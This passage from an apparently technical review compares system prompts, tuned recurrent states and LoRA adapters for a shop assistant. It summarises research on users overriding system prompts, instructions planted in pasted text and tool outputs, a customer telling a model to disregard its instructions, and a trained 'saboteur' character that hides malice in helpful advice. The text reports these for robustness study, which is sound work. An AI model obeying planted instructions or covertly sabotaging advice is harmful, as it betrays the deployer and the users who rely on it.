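The last step uses context distillation to train the hypernetwork over millions of contexts, instead of a separate adapter for each one. Afterwards, a new document needs only one pass. The table shows results on 100 samples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, with scores relative to the model's score when it has the passage in its context.

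| Method | Relative score | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Generated adapter | 0.866 | 0.09 s |
| Context distillation with 20 generated questions | 0.506 | 129 s |
| Context distillation with 100 generated questions | 0.650 | 631 s |
| Context distillation on the test question itself | 0.988 | 9 s |

The generated adapter scored higher than ordinary distillation and took a tiny fraction of the time. But distillation's score was still rising at 100 questions, and Charakorn and colleagues expect it to overtake the generated adapter with hundreds or thousands. If a document changes once a month, the shop has time to run the longer distillation.

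*Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (Derehag, 2026) tested the released hypernetworks independently. On a SQuAD sample, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.882 for word overlap with the correct answers when it could read the passage and 0.755 when it used the generated adapter instead. Among questions that the model answered correctly from the text, 46 per cent of the adapter's wrong answers matched the answer to another question about the same passage. The figure was 10 per cent for the base model, which had neither the passage nor the adapter. The adapter had evidently stored content from the passage but didn't reliably link it to the right question. If the shop's document gave both an opening and a closing time, this kind of error could lead a customer to phone at the wrong hour.

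These tests cover facts, but the shop also wants a style and a disposition. Charakorn and colleagues call safety and alignment prompts prime candidates for conversion into weights, but their main experiments measure question answering. They also warn that the hypernetwork may have learned to treat every later question as being about the document, which would be a problem for an assistant whose customers ask about anything. Text-to-LoRA, from the same group (2025), is closer to the shop's needs because it generates an adapter from a task description. It was equally fast in the *Doc-to-LoRA* comparison but stored documents poorly, which Charakorn and colleagues attribute to its narrow training data. *Parametric Skills* (2026) does something similar with descriptions of skills.

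*vSFT* (2026) points out that an operator with a generator can store and edit adapters as text and produce the weights only when needed. This gives LoRA one of the main advantages of a prompt. To change the closing time, the shop would edit the description and generate a new adapter in under a second, but it would still have to test the result.

Someone has to train the generator first. *Parametric Skills* puts its hypernetwork through general pretraining and then three further stages. A generator that took 100 hours to train on one graphics card would have to replace 1,200 five-minute LoRA runs before it saved any computing time. A single shop would never need that many, but it could use a generator that someone else had released for its model. A company that makes assistants for thousands of shops might find it worthwhile to train its own.

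### Moving a behaviour to another model

An operator can use the same prompt with any model, unlike a tuned state or a LoRA adapter, but its effect may differ between models. Claude Haiku and Gemini, for example, responded in opposite ways to one of Mason's instructions.

A tuned state works only with the model that produced it. RWKV provides a script that merges a state into the model file, so the two can't be mismatched, but recommends keeping them separate.

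An adapter has much the same limitation. Its matrices must match the shape of those it modifies, and they correct particular weights. If the developer releases an updated model of the same shape, the adapter will load but may no longer have the intended effect. At Young's speeds, a service with 100 behaviours would then need about five hours to retrain them as states, or just over eight as adapters. Retesting them would probably take longer. In both cases, the shop can reuse its examples.

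Another possibility is to transfer memory between models. In *Beyond K/V Caches*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted the memory of Qwen3.5-4B or 9B into a form that Qwen3.5-27B could use, so that a service could switch to the larger model during a conversation without making it reread everything. This memory includes attention caches, recurrent states and short convolution histories.

Converting the recurrent states from the smaller model to the larger one is simple. For each recurrent layer in the larger model, Cai and colleagues chose four layers in the smaller one and divided the state matrices into 16 groups. Each group contains two matrices from each of the four small-model layers and three from the large-model layer. The software computes the three new numbers at each position as weighted sums of the eight old numbers at the same position, plus a constant for each sum. This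 requires 27 fitted numbers per group, or 20,736 for all 48 recurrent layers.

Cai and colleagues adjusted the conversion using the larger model's outputs, because matching the larger model's own states more closely could make the model's predictions worse. In one diagnostic, an adjustment cut the error in reconstructing those states from 1.007 to 0.284, but the predictions moved further from their target, with the KL divergence rising from 0.648 to 0.691.

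For a 16,000-token conversation, the handoff took about 0.4 seconds, while the larger model took almost nine seconds to read the text itself. On five benchmarks, the 27B model kept on average 89.9 per cent of its normal score when it started from the 4B model's memory and 94.1 per cent when it started from the 9B model's.

The transfer was less useful than these percentages suggest. On their own, the 4B model averages 71.4 per cent on the benchmarks and the 27B model 81.3. After the handoff from 4B, the 27B model averaged 73.0, so it kept less than a fifth of its advantage. The 9B results are also less certain than they appear. Cai and colleagues say they tested on complete benchmarks, including all 1,319 questions of GSM8K, but no whole number of correct answers out of 1,319 gives the reported 89.06 per cent. That figure matches 171 out of 192, so these scores probably come from a much smaller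 sample.

Nobody appears to have moved a tuned state this way. Cai and colleagues fitted their conversion to states that models produce while reading ordinary text, and a trained state may be quite different. The conversion adds constants, so even an untuned state of zeros would become nonzero. Each pair of models needs its own conversion, and the last stage of fitting alone took about three hours on their hardware. Retraining a state takes three minutes, so conversion could help only an operator who has a large library of states or lacks the original examples.

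### Combining behaviours

A prompt can hold all four of the shop's requirements, and the shop can add a fifth by writing another sentence. With LoRA, the software can add the outputs of two adapters. Leaving out the scaling constants, a layer then computes

$$h=W_0x+B_1A_1x+B_2A_2x .$$

Adding two LoRA adapters together is equivalent to using one adapter whose rank is the sum of theirs. In a single layer with a fixed input, each adapter contributes exactly what it would alone. But each layer's changed output feeds into the next layer, so in later layers each adapter receives vectors that did not occur in its training. Both adapters also act on every token, whether or not they are relevant to it.

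Derehag measured how much damage this can do by combining the adapters for several documents, only one of which contained the answer. Irrelevant documents hardly affected Gemma's accuracy when it had them as text, but with adapters accuracy collapsed as the number of documents grew. To find where the damage occurred, he left all the adapters active in the model's first eight layers and only the relevant one active after that. The score for word overlap was 0.611 with eight documents and 0.111 with 16. The irrelevant adapters had done most of the harm in those first eight layers. Dividing each adapter's contribution by the square root of the number of documents recovered only part of the loss.

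Adapters trained in the ordinary way may combine better than generated ones. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Merger* that generated adapters for different documents point in similar directions, whereas ordinary ones are nearly at right angles to one another. An input that activates one ordinary adapter is therefore less likely to activate another. Even so, merging seems to damage specific content. Derehag cites a 2026 study by Pulici and colleagues in which merging 16 or more trained adapters preserved 87 to 89 per cent of their benefit when the model could consult the source text, but only 12 to 16 per cent when it had to fill in facts from memory. The merger kept a general reading skill that all the adapters shared but lost most of what was particular to each one.

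Published claims about combining tuned states seem to conflict. Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier say that an operator can't use several tuned states together the way they can use several LoRA adapters. Yet Pióro and colleagues successfully mixed states by averaging them.

Part of the disagreement is about what "together" means. A recurrent layer has only one starting state, so the software can't load two files side by side. It can add them, though. After $T$ tokens, what remains of the combined state in one layer is

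$$\big(S_0^{(1)}+S_0^{(2)}\big)G_1G_2\cdots G_T ,$$

where each $G_t$ stands, as before, for what token $t$ does to the existing memory. If the inputs to the layer are the same, this is the sum of what would remain of each state alone. The mathematics is therefore no less favourable than for adapters. In both cases the contributions add up exactly in one layer and interact across layers. Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier report no experiment on combining states, so their statement doesn't show that adding them would fail.

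The two papers also concern different kinds of state. Pióro and colleagues mixed states that the model produced by reading examples, as it might in normal use, and most of their averages combined states for the same task. Averaging eight states, each from four examples, worked about as well as reading all 32 examples in a row. Tuned states come from gradient descent, which isn't constrained to keep them close to anything the model would produce from text, so the average of two tuned states could suit neither behaviour.

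The shop would need to combine different behaviours, such as the formal style and the tax rule. The only evidence in *State Soup* that states can be combined this way is one anecdote. Pióro and colleagues mixed a state produced by counting to fourteen in English with one produced by translating English into French, and the model continued with "quinze", the French for fifteen. They had to weight the two states to get this result and didn't test the method systematically.

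They did measure what happens when separately processed texts should follow one another. For a single recurrent layer, the state after text $A$ and then text $B$ is

$$S_{AB}=S_B+S_A G_B ,$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the states from reading each text alone and $G_B$ is the combined effect of $B$'s tokens on whatever was in memory before them. Pióro and colleagues tried this on 10,000 news articles, using two passages of 100 tokens to predict a third. The formula worked better than a plain average and better than using the second passage alone, but worse than reading both in order. The loss comes from the upper layers, whose inputs for $B$ would have been different if the model had already read $A$.

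The formula also favours the last text, because no later text makes it fade. *Priming* (2026) describes how to remedy this in some recurrent layers of hybrid models by averaging over rotations of the order, so that each text comes last once. The mathematical justification for this likewise covers a single layer.

It is usually easier to combine the sources than the trained numbers. If the shop saves states from prompts, it can put both instructions in one prompt and run the model over that. If it trains a state or an adapter, it can include examples of both behaviours in the same run. Derehag's results support this approach for generated adapters. He converted a user's profile and consolidated memories, which software had distilled from past interactions, into one adapter. The model then scored 39.1 per cent on a test of personal preferences, compared with 39.0 when it read the same material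 as text. (The test offers four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. In both cases the model also read, as text, the records of individual past interactions that the software retrieved for each question.)

Training a separate state for each combination of behaviours becomes impractical when customers can choose their own. Ten optional behaviours allow 1,023 selections, which would take about 51 hours to train at Young's speed. A prompt can include any selection on demand. A reliable way to merge adapters or states would be most valuable here, but nobody has shown that merged states keep several distinct behaviours intact.

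Zhou-Zheng and Pasquier suggest combining a tuned state with an adapter, since the state changes the model's memory and the adapter changes its weights, but they didn't test this. The two aren't fully independent, because an adapter alters the keys and queries through which the model reads its state. A state trained on the original model might therefore work less well once the adapter is active. It would be safer to first train an adapter for what all the assistants have in common, keep it active, and then tune a separate state for each shop. Likewise, if the shop plans to keep its closing time in a short system prompt, the state's training examples should begin with that prompt, so that training shapes the state to work after the model has read the prompt. Retraining the shared adapter would still mean retuning every state that depends on it.

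## Whether later text can override the behaviour

The third premise in the argument for state tuning is that later text easily overrides rules given to a model at run time. This premise favours a tuned state only if system prompts fail often and tuned states fail less often. Researchers have measured how often prompts fail and have some evidence about trained weights, but nobody seems to have run the same tests on tuned states.

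A behaviour can fail in several ways, and a method that prevents one may not prevent another. The table shows four kinds of failure for the kitchen shop.

| Failure | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Override | a contrary instruction | A customer asks for the price before tax and nothing else, and the assistant answers €40. |
| Drift | a long conversation, with no contrary instruction | After forty exchanges about recipes, the formal replies have become chatty. |
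| Distraction | instructions inside supplied text | A customer pastes a supplier's email and asks about the guarantee. The email contains the note "shorten this", so the assistant shortens the email. |
| Loss through fine-tuning | later training of the same model | The shop trains the model on new product descriptions, and it goes back to guessing about Norwegian sockets. |

Override, drift and distraction each spoil one conversation. A loss through fine-tuning affects every customer until somebody notices it.

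### Contrary instructions

In early 2025, there was strong evidence that users could override system prompts. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible instructions, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". They put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message with the task, then swapped the two, which gave 1,200 cases. A program checked which instruction, if either, each answer satisfied. The table shows the percentage of answers that satisfied the system message's instruction.

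| Model | No conflict | Conflict with the user | Conflict, with both instructions labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 75.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 71.4 |

In the last column, the prompt numbered the two instructions and stated which number took priority. This helped every model a great deal, but the shop can't label instructions in its customers' messages.

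Some models seem to have followed the user message over the system message. When the two specified different languages, Qwen always used the one in the user message. But the user's instruction also came later and was next to the task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a message's role from the effect of its position. Laddha and colleagues later tried to separate them.

The models' own tendencies also influenced which instruction they followed. All six tended towards lower case rather than capitals, and towards more than ten sentences rather than fewer than five. A prompt that asks for something a model rarely does by default is therefore probably easier to override. The models seldom mentioned the conflict, doing so in 0.1 per cent of answers for Qwen and up to 20.3 per cent for the larger Llama. The shop therefore couldn't rely on the replies to show that a rule had failed.

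Geng and colleagues count an answer as a failure whenever the model follows the user's instruction over the system prompt's. That standard is right for the tax rule, but a shop that asks for full explanations might be happy for a customer in a hurry to get a short one. Their figures measure how strictly models followed the ranking, not how often a deployer would have objected.

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used more realistic prompts in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*. They adapted 14 system prompts from assistants published on OpenAI's GPT Store and on HuggingChat, a similar service. They wrote 239 messages, some compatible with the prompts and some in conflict. None used tricks aimed at language models. In another 504 cases, the conversation contained worked examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, that could draw the model away from its prompt. GPT-4o judged the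 answers to both sets and agreed with the researchers on 94 per cent of a sample. They also adapted an older test in which users try to make a model break simple rules, sometimes with adversarial tactics. The table gives pass rates in per cent.

| Model | Realistic messages | Distracting examples | Attempts to break rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.3 | 54.6 | 91.7 |
| o3-mini | 83.3 | 81.5 | 93.5 |
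| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.9 | 69.0 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 61.9 | 54.9 |
| Llama, trained on example replies | 50.6 | 29.2 | 78.7 |
| Llama, trained on preference pairs | 72.0 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Llama, trained on both | 66.9 | 81.0 | 83.2 |

Override and distraction need separate tests, because a developer who ran only one could miss a serious weakness. In the Llama rows, training on example replies made the model much better at keeping its rules under attack, but more than halved its score when the conversation contained distracting examples. Training on preference pairs, each with a good reply and a bad one, had almost the opposite effect.

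Models sometimes break rules in the system prompt even when no later text contradicts them. Mu and colleagues added up to 20 if-then rules to the system prompt of an adventure game, and the user contradicted none of them. As the number of rules grew, pass rates approached zero for every model tested, including o3-mini. Any measurement of overriding therefore needs a control without a conflict, like the first column of Geng and colleagues' results.

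An operator can strengthen a prompt without training by using classifier-free guidance. The software computes the next-token probabilities twice, once with the system prompt $c$ and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\log \tilde p(y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\gamma\big[\log p(y\mid c,x)-\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\text{constant}.$$

Here $x$ is the rest of the conversation, and $\gamma=1$ gives the ordinary model with its prompt. Suppose a reply could begin in only two ways, and the prompt raises the probability of the formal opening from 0.4 to 0.6. Setting $\gamma=1.5$ raises that probability further, to 0.69. Guidance raised Llama's score on realistic messages from 47.3 to 57.7 per cent and its score with distracting examples from 61.9 to 78.8 per cent. The drawback is that guidance requires a second computation for every token.

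These models are all old by late-2026 standards, and instruction-hierarchy training has since improved. On a different set of tests, GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranked instruction 94.1 per cent of the time after OpenAI's *IH-Challenge* training. "Easily" is therefore too strong for that model, although about six failures in a hundred would still be a lot for a tax rule. But the shop can tune a state only in a model whose internals it can access, such as Qwen3.5. How well a proprietary model follows prompts is weak evidence of how well Qwen3.5 does, so the premise needs testing on open models.

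Recent work also looks beyond attacks. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, argue that earlier research neglected ordinary disagreements, as when a system prompt requires one output format and a user innocently asks for another. Their method splits the context into single instructions, uses a small language model to find pairs that contradict each other, and passes the result to a constraint solver. The solver chooses which instructions to keep by solving

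$$\max_{z}\ \sum_i B^{K-A_i}z_i\qquad\text{with } z_i+z_j\le 1 \text{ for every contradictory pair.}$$

The variable $z_i$ is 1 if the solver keeps instruction $i$ and 0 if it drops it. $A_i$ is 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the user and 2 for tools and documents, $K$ is the depth of the hierarchy, and $B$ is large enough that one system instruction outweighs any number of lower ones.

If a customer asks for an answer in Norwegian that gives only the price before tax, the second request conflicts with the shop's tax rule. With $K=2$ and $B=10$, the rule is worth 100 and each request is worth 10. Keeping the rule and the language request gives 110, while keeping both requests and dropping the rule gives 20. The solver therefore drops only the tax request, and the model receives the remaining instructions with a note about the rejected one.

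The method can't resolve a conflict that its first steps don't detect. For example, "say when you are unsure" and "answer yes or no" conflict when the question is about Norwegian sockets, even though the sentences themselves don't contradict each other. The method also works only on written instructions. If the shop's formality came from a tuned state or an adapter, the solver would find no instruction that conflicts with a customer's request for slang, so it would keep the request.

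### Instructions inside supplied text

An email that a customer pastes into the conversation is material for the assistant to use. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, tested whether models treat such text as material. Each test case has one task, such as translating or extracting information, and a text with three harmless fragments that resemble instructions, such as editorial comments or leftovers from a user interface. A model passes only if it does the task in the right format and acts on none of the fragments.

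Larger Qwen3 models did worse. With written-out reasoning switched off, the average pass rate fell from 66.0 per cent for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 37.6 per cent for the 235-billion-parameter model. Su and colleagues attribute this to over-interpretation, in which a capable model infers a structure in the document and mistakes stray notes for requests. The leading commercial models generally did better, but none was fully reliable. Reasoning hurt performance in Qwen3's smaller models but helped in three larger ones that use only part of their weights for each token. Reinforcement learning improved robustness by up to 15.5 per cent.

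The trend may partly reflect what the test counts as correct. If a draft contains the comment "revise this paragraph", a large model may revise the paragraph or delete the comment, and some users would want that. The test counts both responses as failures because the model is supposed to treat the text as data and process it as it stands. For the shop, a bigger model isn't necessarily safer with pasted emails.

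Mu and colleagues tested the Llama models against hostile text using AgentDojo, where a model uses tools and some tool outputs contain planted instructions. On the easiest tasks, the untrained model carried out the planted instruction in 4.2 per cent of cases, and the model trained on both replies and preference pairs never did. But the untrained model completed the user's own task only 24.9 per cent of the time, and a model that can barely use its tools will also fail to carry out many planted instructions.

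### Long conversations

Drift is hard to isolate because long conversations usually contain other things that change a model's behaviour. Mu and colleagues came close to measuring it when they varied the number of distracting examples from 5 to 20. Adding examples made the test harder for their best Llama model when each example was a separate exchange between user and assistant, but not when a single user message contained them all.

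The amount of text alone can't explain this difference. With separate exchanges, the context shows the assistant repeatedly doing the unrelated task, and the model may be continuing what looks like its own habit. If so, the shop's assistant could drift in the same way, because each slightly chatty reply becomes an example for the next. The experiment doesn't prove this, because its examples demonstrate a different task, whereas in actual drift nothing in the customer's messages encourages the model to depart from the prompt.

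Drift may also occur because the system prompt receives a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. In a 2024 study of how stable instructions are in dialogues, Li and colleagues proposed a remedy called split-softmax, which increases the attention the model gives to the system message's tokens. Mu and colleagues tried several versions of it and saw little improvement on their tests. Too little attention was therefore probably not the main reason for the failures they measured, though it might still matter in a conversation that drifts without any distraction.

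Drift may affect adapters as well as prompts and tuned states, even though an adapter's weight change doesn't fade. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to suspect this. It examines Tülu 3, an open Ai2 model with public training data. The data include about 250 examples in which the model corrects a false claim about an invention, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane. Tülu 3 learned to deny true claims too, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

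Murray and colleagues then put other exchanges before the question, and the false denials became less common. This happened even when the earlier exchanges had nothing to do with inventions, and even when they showed the assistant denying claims, which should have encouraged more denials. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to give false denials when a short question opened the conversation, and that any preceding text made the prompt less like those it was trained on.

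Tülu 3's denials were an accident and didn't come from a test of LoRA, but the same could happen to a behaviour the shop wants. An adapter trained on 2,000 opening messages might make the assistant admit uncertainty at the start of a conversation and less often later, even though the weight change is constant. To guard against this, the shop should include examples from the middle and end of long conversations when training either an adapter or a state.

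### Later training

Fine-tuning can make a model follow an unchanged system prompt less reliably. After Mu and colleagues trained three Llama chat models on example replies, all three scored lower with distracting examples: Llama 3 8B fell from 53.6 to 35.3 per cent, Llama 3.1 8B from 61.9 to 29.2, and Llama 3.2 3B from 46.6 to 38.3. This happened even though the researchers had chosen the training data to make models follow their system prompts better. A team that fine-tunes a model for some other purpose should expect side effects at least as unpredictable, and should test its old prompt again afterwards.

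Behaviours trained into the weights seem harder to remove by accident. Ai2 trained Tülu 3 in three stages, using example replies, then preference pairs, and finally reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Murray and colleagues measured several unintended habits after each stage. The later stages strengthened some habits and weakened others in ways the researchers couldn't predict, but generally didn't remove them. Even after reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model still pretended to run a Python library when answering mathematics problems, often with wrong results.

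Targeted training can still undo a behaviour. When Murray and colleagues trained models on more examples of accepting true claims about inventions, the models made fewer false denials. Rao and colleagues' adapters switched between good and bad financial advice depending on their most recent training. If the shop continues training its adapter, it should mix in examples of the old behaviours.

Training a second tuned state leaves the first one unchanged, but fine-tuning the model itself may spoil both.

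### Character in the weights

The most direct comparison of trained behaviour with prompting comes from Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*. Companies such as Anthropic train their assistants to have a character, but haven't published the full method. Maiya and colleagues built an open version using LoRA:

1. A person writes about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously".
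2. A second model answers a set of prompts with these statements in its system prompt. The model in training answers the same prompts without them. Direct preference optimisation then trains a rank-64 adapter to favour the second model's answers.
3. The adapted model writes 12,000 texts in which it describes its own character or talks to a copy of itself, and a further adapter trains on these.
4. The software merges the two adapters.

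"Open Character Training" describes training 11 characters, from poetic to malevolent, in each of three models with four to eight billion parameters. The trained characters were more robust to adversarial prompts designed to make a model drop a superficial role than characters produced by a system prompt or by activation steering. Standard benchmarks showed little or no loss of general ability.

This supports the premise that behaviour given at run time is more fragile than trained behaviour, but two of the three models tested were ones in which system prompts are easily overridden. In Geng and colleagues' tests, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message in only 10.1 and 6.8 per cent of conflicts respectively. Prompts might compare much better with training in a model that has learned to give some instructions priority over others.

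The result also applies to only some of the shop's requirements. Maiya and colleagues say that character training changes the manner of a reply more than its content. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined to help, each in its own style. The evidence is therefore relevant to the shop's formal register, and perhaps to the tendency to admit uncertainty, but it doesn't show that an adapter would keep following the tax rule under pressure.

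Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R2A*, tested a character closer to the shop's disposition. Their "accountable professional" asks for missing information, admits when it can't do something, challenges false premises, and holds its position unless someone offers better evidence. They gave this description to Qwen3-8B as a prompt, and separately trained the character into the model's weights. They trained the model first on descriptions and examples of the character, then with reinforcement learning without the prompt. This training changed all the weights, so it isn't evidence about LoRA in particular.

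In a test of persistence, a user keeps pressing the model to change its position in a debate, and the score is the average turn at which the model gives in. The untrained model gave in at turn 2.79. The prompted model gave in slightly sooner, at turn 2.52, even though its prompt told it not to "cave to pressure or flattery". The trained model held out until turn 3.75. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-14B, the trained version again did best.

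### When the assistant should give way

A higher turn number is better only if the model was right to hold its position. Suppose the customer who asked about Norway pastes the manufacturer's specification, which lists Norway among the countries where the kettle works. The assistant should now stop saying it can't confirm this. If it keeps hedging, its behaviour has persisted, but it no longer has the disposition the shop wanted, which was to assert what it has grounds for.

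Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether a model accepts supplied information that contradicts what it has already learned. The untrained model scored 18.0 per cent, the prompted one 17.2 and the trained one 20.2. Training made the model more resistant to pressure without making it less likely to accept evidence, so the two aims don't have to conflict. But all three models got about four in five of these cases wrong, and such a model may also reject a customer's correct information. A model that accepted everything customers pasted would be dangerous too, because it would accept a forged price list.

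The shop's other requirements differ in how firmly they should hold. A customer who struggles with formal English has a good reason to ask for simpler language, and the shop would probably want the assistant to agree, but no customer should be able to change the tax rule. A system prompt can state this difference in a sentence, such as "write formally unless the customer asks for plainer language". For an adapter or a tuned state, the training examples would have to include both requests that the assistant grants and requests that it refuses.

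Persistence can also be a problem for the shop. If an adapter has learned the 18:00 closing time and the line starts closing at 17:00, the quickest correction is to put the new time in the system prompt, but a behaviour that resists customers' messages may resist the system prompt too. Murray and colleagues measured how well prompts correct trained habits in Anthropic's Claude models, some of which had odd faults. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. The researchers searched for such faults again with Anthropic's published system prompts in place and found that the prompts greatly reduced the faults but didn't remove them.

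The improvement may have come from the prompts' detailed descriptions of good behaviour, or simply from having more text, as with Tülu 3's denials. Testing an irrelevant prompt of the same length would distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, the shop could use a prompt as a temporary correction while it retrains the adapter, but shouldn't rely on it permanently.

Persistence is just as useful to someone with bad intentions. One of the 11 characters that Maiya and colleagues trained was a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. A deployer who discovered such a character in an adapter should unload the adapter, because a warning in the system prompt would be a poor defence.

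### What fading predicts for a tuned state

No published tests appear to measure how well a tuned state withstands contrary instructions or long conversations. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) found that some inputs can erase information held in recurrent states, but it studied information from the text, not trained starting states.

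A starting state fades over a conversation, so later text should override it easily. Late in a conversation, little of the state may be left when a customer asks for an informal reply, and the request adds a fresh instruction to the same memory. Even without such a request, the formal register should weaken as the state fades. In a hybrid such as Qwen3.5, a system prompt should resist later text better than a starting state, because the attention layers still store its words. State-offset tuning and LoRA should also resist it better, because they act at every token.

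If a customer tells the model to disregard its instructions, it won't ignore a tuned state, because the state contains no written instructions. This gives little protection, since the customer can still ask for an informal reply.

These predictions should not be treated as evidence, because training may have stored the behaviour in parts of the state that decay slowly. Nobody has measured this for a state trained on long conversations. Young's tuned states also changed whole answers when their measured influence was almost gone, so the size of the remaining influence is a poor guide to its effect.

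The model's own replies might also preserve a behaviour after the state has faded. If the state makes the first reply formal, that reply stays in the context, and the model may continue in the same style. This would help the formal register more than the disposition, which shows only when a customer asks something the assistant can't answer. That might not happen for an hour, and by then the state would be weak and the context would contain no earlier example to follow.

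Training might even make a tuned state resist some later requests but not others. The shop could include training examples in which a customer demands the price before tax and the assistant still gives €48, and others in which a customer asks for simpler language and gets it. It is unknown whether a starting state can store this distinction for thousands of tokens.

An experiment on Qwen3.5-4B could answer most of these questions. The researchers would write one system prompt and distil it into a starting state, a state offset and a LoRA adapter, adjusting each until all four methods had the same effect on the first reply. They would then insert conversations of different lengths, with and without a contrary request at the end. Let $m_0$ be the share of first replies that show the behaviour with a given method and $b_0$ the share without it, and let $m_t$ and $b_t$ be the same shares after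 $t$ tokens of conversation. The part of the method's effect that survives is

$$R_t=\frac{m_t-b_t}{m_0-b_0}.$$

Suppose 90 per cent of first replies are formal with the tuned state and 40 per cent without it. After a customer asks for informality, the figures fall to 50 and 10 per cent. The tuned model's formality has dropped by 40 points, but the state's effect has shrunk only from 50 points to 40, so $R_t=40/50=0.8$. Without the untuned model as a control, the state would look much more fragile than it is.

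The researchers should also repeat the test with the assistant's earlier replies rewritten in a neutral style. If the tuned state kept its effect only when the original formal replies remained in the context, those replies would be sustaining the behaviour, and it would be about as easy to override as an ordinary conversational habit. If the effect survived the rewriting, the state itself would have lasted, and the prediction based on fading would be wrong.

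## What each method can transfer: style, dispositions, skills, rules and facts

A method that can transfer one kind of content, whether style, dispositions, skills, rules or facts, may fail to transfer another. The fourth premise in the argument for state tuning is that a tuned state can carry a disposition, but most published states set a writing style. The shop also needs to transfer a rule and a fact, and other operators want skills such as solving programming problems.

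### Eliciting and teaching

A method can elicit something the model's weights already hold, or teach the model something they don't. Eliciting is enough for formal English, because the model's training data contains plenty of it, but the method has to teach the model the shop's closing time.

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) gives the example of a model given the sentence "I didn't enjoy the movie". In training, the model may have seen such sentences followed by a complaint about the acting, a negative-sentiment label or a French translation. It can already produce all three, so a prompt only has to select one.

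Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, put this in terms of probability. They treat a trained model as a weighted mixture of predictors, one for each task $\tau$ that its training covered. After a prefix $s$ and some text $x_{<n}$, it predicts the next token with

$$P(x_n\mid s,x_{<n})=\int P(x_n\mid x_{<n},\tau)\,P(\tau\mid s,x_{<n})\,d\tau .$$

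The prefix appears only in the second factor, the weight on each task. A long enough prefix can concentrate that weight on one task from training, but it can't add a task to the mixture.

They tested this on coin tosses, with a small Transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. Both networks first learned to predict tosses of coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. The first target was a single coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time, and a soft prompt of six trained virtual tokens brought both networks close to the best possible score. The second target was a mixture in which each sequence came from one of two coins, one landing heads 20 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. No kind of prefix reached the best possible score on the mixture, but full fine-tuning did, as did LoRA on the Transformer.

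The mixture is hard because no single set of extra tosses in the prefix can correct the original predictor in every case. After six heads in ten tosses, someone who knows that only those two coins exist should give the next head a probability of 76 per cent. The original predictor, which starts by treating every bias as equally likely, gives 58 per cent. Extra heads in the prefix would raise this figure, but they would also raise the figure after four heads in ten tosses, which should be only 24 per cent.

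It is hard to tell by experiment whether a method has elicited an ability or taught it. Success with a trained prefix doesn't show that the model already had the ability, because prefixes can also work on networks with random weights, where knowledge of the task must come from the prefix. Genewein and colleagues trained soft prompts for a Transformer with random weights, and its predictions on the coin tasks were close to the best possible, although they soon got worse on sequences longer than those used for tuning. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a single attention layer with random weights can approximate any reasonably smooth function if it has the right soft prompt.

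An untrained network is therefore a useful control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained prefixes for GPT-2 and for a copy with random weights. The prefix on the random copy did barely better than always giving the most common answer, but much better than chance, so it had at least learned from the examples which answer was most common. Nobody seems to have run this control on a tuned state. In the coin experiments, soft prompts of six virtual tokens had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, which hints that recurrent networks depend more on what their weights already do. But these prompts can reach only some of the states that direct training can.

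Repeated failure doesn't prove that a model lacks a skill either. A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails ten times in a row 82 per cent of the time. Young's tuned state solved some programming problems that the untuned model had failed ten times, but this doesn't show that the tuning taught the model to solve them. A made-up fact gives a clearer test. The untuned model's weights don't contain the closing time of an invented shop, so if the tuned model gives the right time more often than chance, the tuning supplied it.

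### What a prefix can and cannot change

Petrov and colleagues worked out what a prefix does inside a Transformer. Suppose token $t$ gives the share $a_{t,i}$ of its attention to each earlier token $i$, and the layer's output is $o_t$. Now put one trained entry in front of the text, with the value $v_p$, and let $\pi_t$ be the share of attention it attracts. The other tokens' scores stay the same and only the total they are divided by grows, so

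$$a'_{t,i}=(1-\pi_t)\,a_{t,i},\qquad o'_t=(1-\pi_t)\,o_t+\pi_t\,v_p .$$

If a token gave 60 per cent of its attention to "kettle" and 40 per cent to "Norway", and the prefix takes half of the total, the shares become 30 and 20 per cent, so the ratio is still three to two. The prefix also pulls the output towards a vector, $v_p$. The customer's text affects how strong this pull is but doesn't change $v_p$ itself.

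Several prefix entries together can pull the attention output towards any mixture of their values. But in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, how attention was split among the entries hardly varied with the input, so the extra entries added less flexibility than they could have.

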